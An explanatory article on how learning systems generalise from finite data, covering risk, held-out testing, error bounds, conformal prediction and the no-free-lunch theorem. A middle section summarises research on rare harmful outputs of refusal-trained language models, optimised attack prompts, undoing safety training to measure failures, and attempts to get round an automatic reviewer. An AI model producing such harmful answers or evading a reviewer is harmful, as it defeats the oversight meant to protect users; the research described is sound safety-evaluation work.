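# Generalisation from finite training data to unlimited future inputs

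## The problem: a finite sample and an unlimited future

In machine learning and statistics, generalisation is the step from cases a learner has seen to cases it has not. A learning program takes a finite set of examples, each an input paired with the right output, and returns a rule that gives an output for any input. People then apply the rule to cases whose right output nobody knows yet, for as long as it seems to work. They can count how many of the original examples the rule gets right, but they care about how well it will do on future inputs, which no one can measure in advance.

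People were generalising from finite data to future cases long before computers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used the birth and death records of Breslau, a town of about 34,000 people, to make a table of how many were alive at each age. From the table he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so price a life annuity. (The English crown was then selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too low a price for young buyers and too high for old ones.) Halley relied on future deaths following the recorded pattern, without a theory of why people die when they do. Statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s, is the mathematical study of when that kind of reliance is justified.

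### Inputs, labels and where they come from

An example from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to tell from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Those two measurements are the input, and the label is "tasty" or "not tasty". The sample is the handful of papayas the newcomer has examined and then eaten. A predictor, also called a "hypothesis", "classifier" or "model", is any function from inputs to labels, such as "tasty if the colour is near orange and the flesh gives a little". Training is any procedure that takes the sample and returns a predictor.

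A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. When the output is a quantity, such as a baby's birth weight estimated from ultrasound measurements, a common choice is the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

In the theory, the papayas come from a probability distribution over pairs of input and label. This distribution is fixed and unknown to the learner. It covers labels as well as inputs because the same measurements can go with different labels. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and people who label e-mails as spam or not spam make mistakes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are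 men, any predictor that uses only height will be wrong about at least 40% of them. The best attainable score is therefore often well short of perfect, and more data of the same sort will not improve it.

The theory allows this distribution to have any shape, but it makes a strong assumption about how the sample is drawn. The standard assumption, abbreviated iid for "independent and identically distributed", is that every example is a separate draw from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht use the population of eligible American voters as an illustration. Iid sampling would mean picking one voter uniformly at random from the whole list, then picking each subsequent voter from the whole list in the same way. Real pollsters can't fully achieve this, because some people are out and others decline to answer.

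How far the assumption holds depends on the task. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it is safe for handwritten digits if the digits come from many different writers. In drug discovery it fails badly. Testing a chemical compound for useful properties takes expensive laboratory work, so chemists choose carefully which compounds to test, and the compounds with known labels are not a random sample of anything. Sometimes it is hard even to say what the assumption would mean. Hardt and Recht give the example of taking a random sample of spoken English sentences. Textbooks mostly set these problems aside and study the many difficulties that remain even when the sampling is perfect.

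### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

Write $f$ for a predictor, $(X, Y)$ for an input and label drawn at random from the distribution, and $\ell$ for the loss. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on such a draw:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

It is the average loss over everything the distribution can produce, with each case weighted by its probability. Under the 0-1 loss, it is the probability that $f$ gets the next example wrong. Computing it requires knowing the distribution.

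The empirical risk is the same average over the $n$ examples of a sample $S$:

$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Anyone who has the sample can compute this one. Under the 0-1 loss it is the fraction of the sample that $f$ gets wrong.

The generalisation gap is the difference $R(f) - R_S(f)$, with the training sample as $S$. If a predictor errs on 2% of the papayas that the newcomer tasted and would err on 9% of those in the market, the gap is 7 percentage points. Hardt and Recht write the relation as a tautology:

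$$R(f) = R_S(f) + (R(f) - R_S(f))$$

This identity is trivially true, but it usefully separates two tasks. Optimisation makes the empirical risk small, and the programmer can measure its progress during training. The gap depends on the unknown risk, so it cannot be computed directly from the training sample, and any claim about it needs an assumption about where the data came from.

The word "generalise" is used in two ways. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) says that an algorithm generalises if the predictor it returns has a small risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the word for a small gap, whatever the risk. A predictor that answers "not tasty" for every papaya does about as badly in the market as it did on the sample. Its gap is close to zero, so it generalises in the second sense, but it is useless. A small gap means only that the empirical risk is a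 fair estimate of the risk, so a useful predictor must also have a small empirical risk.

This suggests choosing, from a set of candidate predictors, one with the lowest empirical risk. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, and much of machine learning consists of ways to carry it out. The set of candidates is called the hypothesis class. For papayas, it might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. Someone has to choose the class before looking at the data, ideally using some knowledge of papayas.

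An example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf shows why the choice matters. Suppose someone measures the force needed to pull objects of various weights across a rough surface, and the plotted points lie almost on a straight line. A straight line misses most of the points slightly, while a winding curve can pass through all of them. Whichever of the two is the true relation, the other has a high risk. The curve has the lower empirical risk, but a physicist would favour the line, on the ground that points do not fall so nearly into a row by accident. That judgement comes from the physicist's experience of such measurements and is not part of the formula for $R_S$.

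### The lookup table

A predictor can get a perfect score on its training sample and still be of little use on new inputs. In an extreme case, a predictor stores every papaya in the sample with its label. It returns the stored label for any papaya that exactly matches a stored one, and "not tasty" for every other papaya.

The table's empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible value, on every sample, provided that identical papayas never carry different labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out its risk for a simple distribution. Papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2 on the chart, and the tasty ones are those inside a smaller square of area 1. Colour and softness vary continuously, so the chance that a new papaya exactly matches a stored one is zero. The table therefore labels every new papaya "not tasty". Half of them are tasty, so its risk is 1/2, the same as for tossing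 a coin. Tasting a million more papayas would not help, because a finite list of points takes up no area on the chart.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also point out that a polynomial can reproduce the table's behaviour exactly, if values of zero or above are read as "tasty". A learner that searches a class of ordinary formulas for the lowest empirical risk may therefore return the equivalent of a lookup table, even if nobody set out to build one.

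Memorising can work when inputs recur. In the same book, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every e-mail the user has marked as spam and discards new messages that match one of them. It stops a message that a spammer resends unchanged, but if the spammer changes one word, the message reaches the inbox. A filter that instead picks out words typical of spam can try to classify new messages, but it risks misclassifying them because those words may be typical of spam only in that user's old mail.

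### Holding data back

A lookup table of the training examples can score as well on them as a predictor that has learned a general pattern. Practitioners therefore set aside some of their data before training and use it to tell the two apart.

*Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes the usual division of data into three sets. The training set is for fitting each predictor. The validation set is for comparing variants, such as polynomials of different degrees, and picking one. The notes strictly limit the test set to reporting how well the final choice does.

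Comparing the variants on the training set favours larger classes of predictors. If one class contains another, it will always fit the training data at least as well, whether or not it has captured a real pattern. The notes give the example of fitting a constant and a straight line to the same points and scoring both by squared error. The line can never do worse, because a constant is a line with a slope of zero. Even if the outputs are random noise, some other slope will almost always fit them a little better.

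Keeping the parts separate takes some care. Many pipelines subtract the average input from every input, and that average has to come from the training set alone, otherwise information about the held-out inputs leaks into the predictor. There is no correct proportion for the split. Papers often use 80% for training and 10% for each of the other two parts, though according to the notes this habit has no real justification. Every example held back is one the predictor cannot learn from, but a very small test set gives a score too noisy to be of much use. A confidence limit gives an exact measure of how precisely a test set of a given size estimates the risk.

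With the largest current models, the separation between training and test data is in doubt. Moritz Hardt raises the problem in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and whoever evaluates one usually does not know what was in them. If the training data included material close to the test questions, the test no longer uses unseen examples, and a weaker model that trained on more of that material may score higher than a better one.

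### Two kinds of unlimited future

"Unlimited future inputs" can refer to two different situations, and much disagreement about how much to trust a good test score comes from confusing them.

Suppose that the newcomer settles on the island and buys papayas at the same market for life, and that the harvest never changes. The future is unlimited in the sense that the draws never end, but each draw comes from the distribution that produced the sample, so the risk stays the same however long the future is. A predictor with a risk of 5% will misjudge an average of 5 papayas in every 100, in the first year and in the fortieth. Risk is a rate, so the number of mistakes grows without end as the draws continue, and even a predictor that errs once in a million draws will eventually err.

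Now suppose that the newcomer sails to another island, where a different variety of papaya grows. No papaya of that variety could have been in the sample, and the risk at the old market doesn't measure how well the newcomer will judge the new variety. The same problem can arise when new inputs differ in size rather than kind. Someone might train a program to add numbers on examples with at most ten digits and then give it numbers with a hundred. Because any finite sample has a longest example, there are always longer inputs that it doesn't include.

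Even if we bring the long inputs back under the first heading by choosing a distribution that gives every length some probability, failures on sufficiently long inputs barely affect the risk, however many there are. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the total probability of all inputs beyond some length is less than one in a million. A predictor that is wrong about every input past that length can still have a risk of less than one in a million.

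The classical theory concerns unlimited draws from one source. Hardt and Recht define generalisation as doing well on more data from the same source, and "decidedly *not*" on data from others. But the University of Edinburgh notes call the assumption that future examples will come from the test distribution "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes.

### Four ways in which a good score can mislead

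1. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance. On an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, the newcomer may happen to taste only bad ones, and the rule "no papaya is tasty" will then have an empirical risk of zero and a risk of 70%.
2. Somebody may have selected the predictor for its success on the same data that supply the score. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans: test enough colours for a link with acne, and sooner or later one of them will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.
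3. Several predictors may agree on all the available data and disagree elsewhere, in which case the training procedure is underspecified. If every soft papaya in the sample was orange and every hard one green, a rule about colour and a rule about softness can have identical scores until a soft green papaya turns up.
4. The distribution may change between the sample and the use. A program that learned to read digits from the handwriting of census staff may have to read the handwriting of high-school students.

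## What a test on fresh data establishes

A test is most informative when the predictor is final and the test examples are fresh iid draws from the distribution on which people will use it. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $R(f)$. The empirical risk on the test set is the fraction of tosses that come up wrong, and probability theory bounds how far this fraction is likely to be from $R(f)$.

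### The margin of error

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard limit in 1963. It covers any loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed predictor $f$ and a test set $S'$ of $m$ examples,

$$P\big(|R(f) - R_{S'}(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

The left-hand side is the probability, over the draw of the test set, that the test score misses the risk by more than $\varepsilon$. For a margin at 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

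$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 test examples this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a predictor errs on 5% of them, its risk lies between 3.6% and 6.4%, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that at most one in twenty test sets drawn this way would give an error rate further than that from the true risk. The margin shrinks only with the square root of $m$, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million examples.

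The margin doesn't depend on the predictor's size, so a rule with two coefficients and a neural network with a trillion get the same margin from the same test. It doesn't depend on the number of future inputs either, because risk is a rate, but the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes. The inequality is also conservative, because it must hold even in the noisiest case, a predictor that is wrong half the time. For a predictor that errs on about 1% of 10,000 examples, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.2 percentage points.

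The predictor must be fixed before the test. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) explains why the same reasoning fails on the training set. When a fixed predictor is tested on fresh examples, its losses are independent draws from one distribution. The training examples, however, helped determine the predictor, and another sample would have produced another predictor with other losses. The lookup table from the papaya market has an empirical risk of zero on its 10,000 training papayas, but its risk is 1/2. If Hoeffding's inequality applied, a gap that large would have a probability of at most $2e^{-5000}$, yet it occurs every time with the table. Schmidt points out that choosing a model's settings by their score on held-out data breaks the condition in the same way.

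### What the average hides

Risk is a single number for the whole distribution, so very different predictors can have the same risk. Suppose 1% of the papayas in the market belong to an unusual variety, and the newcomer's rule misjudges all of those and 1% of the rest. Its risk is about 2%. A rule that misjudges 2% of every variety has almost the same risk, so this kind of test score will not distinguish the two.

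Anyone who suspects the problem can score the unusual variety separately. But a test set of 10,000 papayas will contain only about 100 of that variety, and Hoeffding's margin for 100 examples is 13.6 points. If a variety turns up once in 100,000 papayas, about nine in ten test sets of that size won't contain any.

The 0-1 loss also counts every mistake equally. A different loss can give dangerous mistakes more weight, but the margin then grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst mistake has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 10,000 examples determine the average loss per use only to within the equivalent of 13.6 ordinary mistakes, which is practically uninformative.

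A model's output can also depend on chance. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmful answer after getting a harmless one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

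### When the test finds no failures

When failures would be very serious, we hope to see none in the test. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a much looser bound on the failure rate than a direct calculation does.

Let $p$ be the unknown probability of failure on one use. The chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Any value of $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean test, so the 95% upper limit is the $p$ for which

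$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, hence

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, about forty times tighter than the limit from Hoeffding's inequality. One failure in the $n$ trials raises the rule-of-three limit to about $4.7/n$.

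An upper bound of three failures in 10,000 uses allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. Certifying a failure rate below one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion trials without a failure. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never observed to become prominent in use.

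The limit also makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) further trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret codes, instead of a plain equality test whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs each of the original and further-trained models typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, both failure rates are then below 0.15%, which does not show whether the extra training made failures rarer. Establishing that it had took a few hundred thousand runs. The same team notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a share of 0.0% for attempts to get round an automatic reviewer. An upper limit cannot be calculated from that figure without the number of runs behind it.

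### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures treats all trials without a failure alike, although some may have come much closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use this difference. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may get only refusals in a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They use the probabilities from a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of future queries.

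The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and they assume one of these, the Gumbel. The logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$ is then nearly a straight line in $\psi$ at the high end. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the fraction $1/n$, and convert the score there back into a probability.

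Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.5, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 5 in a million, and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0, or 6 in 10,000. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, so extending the line gives a score of −1.0 for the worst query in 100,000, a probability of 6.6%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably not have elicited the behaviour at all.

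In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

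In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. They note that the forecast assumes the tail stays straight as far out as the forecast goes, and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will turn out worst. The second assumption can fail even under perfect iid sampling, when some kind of input is too rare to be likely to appear in the test set but common enough to be likely to appear in deployment. In one of their constructed experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one.

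Schwarzer and Niekum observe that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones. Instead of improving the forecasting method, they propose retraining the model until the forecast fits it. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. They also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

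### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make failures more frequent in the test and then correct for the change. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the real distribution $p$, and weights each failure $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$. A failure that is 10,000 times likelier under $q$ than under $p$ counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The sum of these weights divided by the number of draws equals the real failure rate in expectation, as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$.

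Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to expect in a sample. They used very small language models so that they could measure the true probabilities directly, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They selected output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect plain sampling to produce the token even once. Two kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by a method that needs no example of the rare output. This method splits the model's internal activations on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into billions of synthetic cases.

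Importance sampling depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the ranking of methods also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Their own method approaches the failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. It mostly did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

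With full-size models, the practical gains so far have been in estimating the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled from deliberately unsafe versions of each model and reweighted the answers, which matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about the next. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the effect of safety training on the model's token probabilities until failures became common, measured the failure rate there, and worked back to the original model's rate. Their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count in 37 of 41 cases, and about 1,000 labelled runs were enough for rates down to roughly one in 100,000.

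These methods greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but their developers could check them only against failure rates high enough to measure by direct counting. For rarer failures, the user has to assume that the tail continues as before or that the altered distribution covers every way of failing, whereas the rule of three needs only the iid assumption.

### Intervals with a guaranteed hit rate

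A user can also choose the error rate in advance and accept an answer as imprecise as that rate requires. Split conformal prediction does this by returning a range of labels instead of a single one. For example, a doctor using a predictor that estimates a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements might want a range that contains the true weight 90% of the time.

1. Set aside 999 births that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
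2. For each of them, compute the size of the error, $|y_i - f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the 999 errors and take the 900th smallest. Call it $q$. (In general, for $n$ cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.)
4. For every new baby, report the range from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

The range contains the true weight whenever the new error is no larger than $q$. The new birth and the 999 old ones are 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution, and the predictor treats them all alike, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The chance that it ranks in the first 900 is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise it. This holds even for a poor predictor, but $q$ is then large and the ranges are too wide to be useful to the doctor.

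The 90% is an average over calibration sets and over babies. The hit rate varies little between calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases, the true hit rate of the finished ranges will usually lie between 88% and 92%. It can vary much more between different kinds of baby. Suppose that 5% of the babies are twins, and that the predictor's error on any twin is larger than on any single baby. The 900th smallest error will almost certainly belong to a single baby. The ranges will then contain the true weight for about 95% of single babies and no twins, though the overall rate will still be 90%.

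Calibrating twins separately fixes this, if someone thinks to do it and has enough twins. As with the rule of three, very small miss rates require very many cases. A finite range that misses at most once in a billion needs at least 999,999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the required position in the sorted list is past its end.

Calibration can't be done separately for every possible input. When measurements vary continuously, no baby in the calibration set has exactly the same measurements as the next baby. Without assuming that similar measurements go with similar weights, the data place no limit on what that next baby may weigh. A method guaranteed to give a range containing the true weight with 90% probability for each possible set of measurements, whatever the distribution, would have to return infinitely long ranges most of the time.

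## Why learning needs assumptions, and what a restricted class guarantees

Any prediction about unseen cases needs an assumption to connect them with seen ones, whether it concerns birth weights or anything else. David Hume raised this difficulty about reasoning in general in 1739. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. Arguing that expecting patterns to continue has worked well in the past is circular, because it assumes that what worked in the past will go on working. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Learning theory doesn't solve it, but takes an assumption as given and works out what follows from it and how many examples that requires.

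### Grue emeralds and untasted papayas

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "expect patterns to continue" isn't a definite instruction, because any set of observations fits many patterns. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both patterns equally well. But an emerald first observed in 2050 will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does.

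Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it by defining a partner word, "bleen", with the two colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the word with the hidden date. Nearly everyone sensibly predicts that future emeralds will be green, but the preference for green comes from the person and not from the emeralds.

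The same thing happens in an example small enough to list every possibility. Suppose the newcomer to the papaya island records only whether a fruit is orange, soft and fragrant, and fruits of the same kind always taste the same. There are eight kinds of fruit, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label the kinds as tasty or not. The newcomer has tasted five kinds. The last three columns show how three rules that fit all five results label each kind.

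| Orange | Soft | Fragrant | Tasted | All three features | Soft and fragrant | At least two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| no | no | yes | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| no | yes | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| yes | no | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| yes | yes | yes | tasty | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| no | yes | yes | ? | bad | tasty | tasty |
| yes | no | yes | ? | bad | bad | tasty |
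| yes | yes | no | ? | bad | bad | tasty |

Each kind tasted halves the number of rules that still fit, so five tastings cut 256 rules to eight. Those eight cover every combination of verdicts on the three untasted kinds. Each untasted kind is tasty under four of the rules and bad under the other four, so whatever the newcomer guesses, an average of 1.5 of the three guesses will be right across the eight rules, which is no better than tossing a coin. All eight rules are also fairly natural ("orange, and also soft or fragrant" is another), so throwing out contrived rules like grue wouldn't identify the correct one.

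Tasting three more fruits would cover every case, but most real problems have too many possible inputs for that. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take $2^{784}$ forms, a number with 237 digits, so no dataset will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning* contains a general version of the papaya table. Take any learning procedure for yes-or-no labels, and give it $n$ examples from a domain of more than $2n$ possible inputs. There is then a task on which, with probability at least 1/7, it returns a predictor whose risk is at least 1/8. The labels in this task contain no noise, so a perfect predictor exists. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, and the proof is short. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a version with coin tosses:

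1. Take $2n$ inputs, all equally likely to come up, and toss a fair coin once for each to fix its label.
2. The sample covers at most $n$ of these inputs, so a new input lies outside it with probability at least 1/2.
3. On an input outside the sample, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2, because the coin for that input is independent of everything the learner saw.
4. The expected risk, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4. At least one particular labelling must do as badly as the average, and that labelling is the hard task.
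5. A risk is never above 1. If the learner's risk on the hard task reached 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its expected value would be less than $\frac{1}{7} \cdot 1 + \frac{6}{7} \cdot \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{4}$, which contradicts step 4.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive step 3 by counting. For any input outside the sample, they pair each labelling with the one that differs from it only at that input. Both labellings produce the same sample, so the learner returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor is wrong about the input under exactly one of them. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises their theorem in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

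The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 come from a domain only twice as large as the sample. An exercise in the same book covers larger domains. If there are at least $k$ times as many inputs as examples, some noiseless task gives the learner an expected risk of at least $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2k}$. With 100 times as many inputs, this lower bound is 49.5%.

The hard task is chosen after the learner and $n$, and it depends on both. Another learner will do perfectly on it, for example one that ignores the data and always returns the right rule for that task. Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that there need not be any single task on which a given learner fails however much data it gets. With 2,000 examples, the learner may succeed on the task that was hard with 1,000, but another task will then be hard.

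David Wolpert published a different version in 1996. He counted only errors on inputs outside the sample and averaged them over all possible tasks, giving each task equal weight. Every learner then has the same average error, whether it is the best current neural network or a learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds. That error is exactly 50% with two labels and higher with more. A formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives 90% for ten labels.

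### Real tasks are not random ones

People often cite these theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist and that every problem therefore needs its own method. Sutherland quotes a website's claim that the result "calls the whole of science into question", and replies that the world is not uniformly random. We know from experience that some hypothesis classes have worked better than others.

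Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to measure how far real tasks are from random ones. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list itself. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all strings of a given length can be output by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string, which for 20 bits is about one string in 500,000. Wolpert's average weights every labelling equally, so almost all of the weight falls on labellings with no pattern, which no method could learn.

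Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels, to show that the labels have patterns. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a coding scheme can store a yes-or-no label in about 0.15 bits instead of one. They added the bits for all the labels to the bits needed to describe the network and the decoding program. The total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of small images. This would have been practically impossible if the labels were random.

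Goldblum and colleagues also found that learners built for one kind of data did reasonably well on another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. The networks performed well even though they are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and these pixels were not. The probability that GPT-3, a language model, gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates the sequence. GPT-2 gave higher probability to repetitive sequences even before training, when its weights were random. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can handle a very wide range of real tasks.

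This is a good reply to anyone who uses Wolpert's average to argue against general-purpose learners, but it doesn't answer Hume. The evidence consists of datasets people have already collected, probably because somebody expected to find a pattern in them. Concluding that the next dataset will also be compressible is another induction. Goodman's problem also remains, because the length of a program depends on the language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator, which hardly matters for huge datasets, but in a language with "grue" built in, "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter rule.

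Sutherland discusses a similar argument from 2024, in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim that human-like AI is computationally infeasible. In Sutherland's restatement, their theorem relies on a widely held assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Under that assumption, for every fast learning algorithm there is a distribution that some predictor in a rich class handles perfectly but on which the algorithm does not do noticeably better than guessing. Other distributions are easy, such as one in which the right response is always the same. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and it takes a separate argument to show that a particular task, such as reproducing human behaviour, is close to the worst case.

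### What a restricted class buys

The usual way to put an assumption into a learner is to restrict its hypothesis class. The risk of the predictor $\hat f$ that it returns from a class $H$ then has two parts:

$$R(\hat f) = \min_{f \in H} R(f) + \Big(R(\hat f) - \min_{f \in H} R(f)\Big)$$

The first term is the approximation error, the risk of the best predictor in the class. It measures how good the assumption was, and more data will not reduce it. The second is the estimation error, the extra risk from picking a predictor using a finite sample.

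Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the trade-off with a program that predicts heart attacks. One version marks out a rectangle using blood pressure and body-mass index. Another marks out a box using those two measurements plus age, physical activity and income. The class of boxes can express everything the class of rectangles can, so its approximation error is no higher and may be much lower. But with few patients on record, it is more likely to fit accidents of the sample.

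Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard definition of success for the estimation part. A class $H$ is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a sample size $n(\varepsilon, \delta)$ that work for every distribution: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$R(\hat f) \le \min_{f \in H} R(f) + \varepsilon$$

In "probably approximately correct" (PAC), "probably" refers to the probability $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to the margin $\varepsilon$. This is the "agnostic" version of the definition; the original covers only distributions for which some predictor in $H$ has zero risk. The sample size may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $H$, but not on the unknown distribution, so the guarantee is called distribution-free. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not PAC learnable.

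A finite class always is. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for any one predictor fixed in advance, but not for one that a learner picks after seeing the sample. The solution is to ask for a sample that misleads about no predictor in the class. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. With $|H|$ predictors in the class,

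$$P\big(\text{some } f \in H \text{ has } |R(f) - R_S(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in $H$ has a gap of at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A class has uniform convergence when a limit like this holds for the whole class at once and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution. The learner can then choose from the class by any method, including a long search for the lowest empirical risk, and the limit still applies, as long as the class was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

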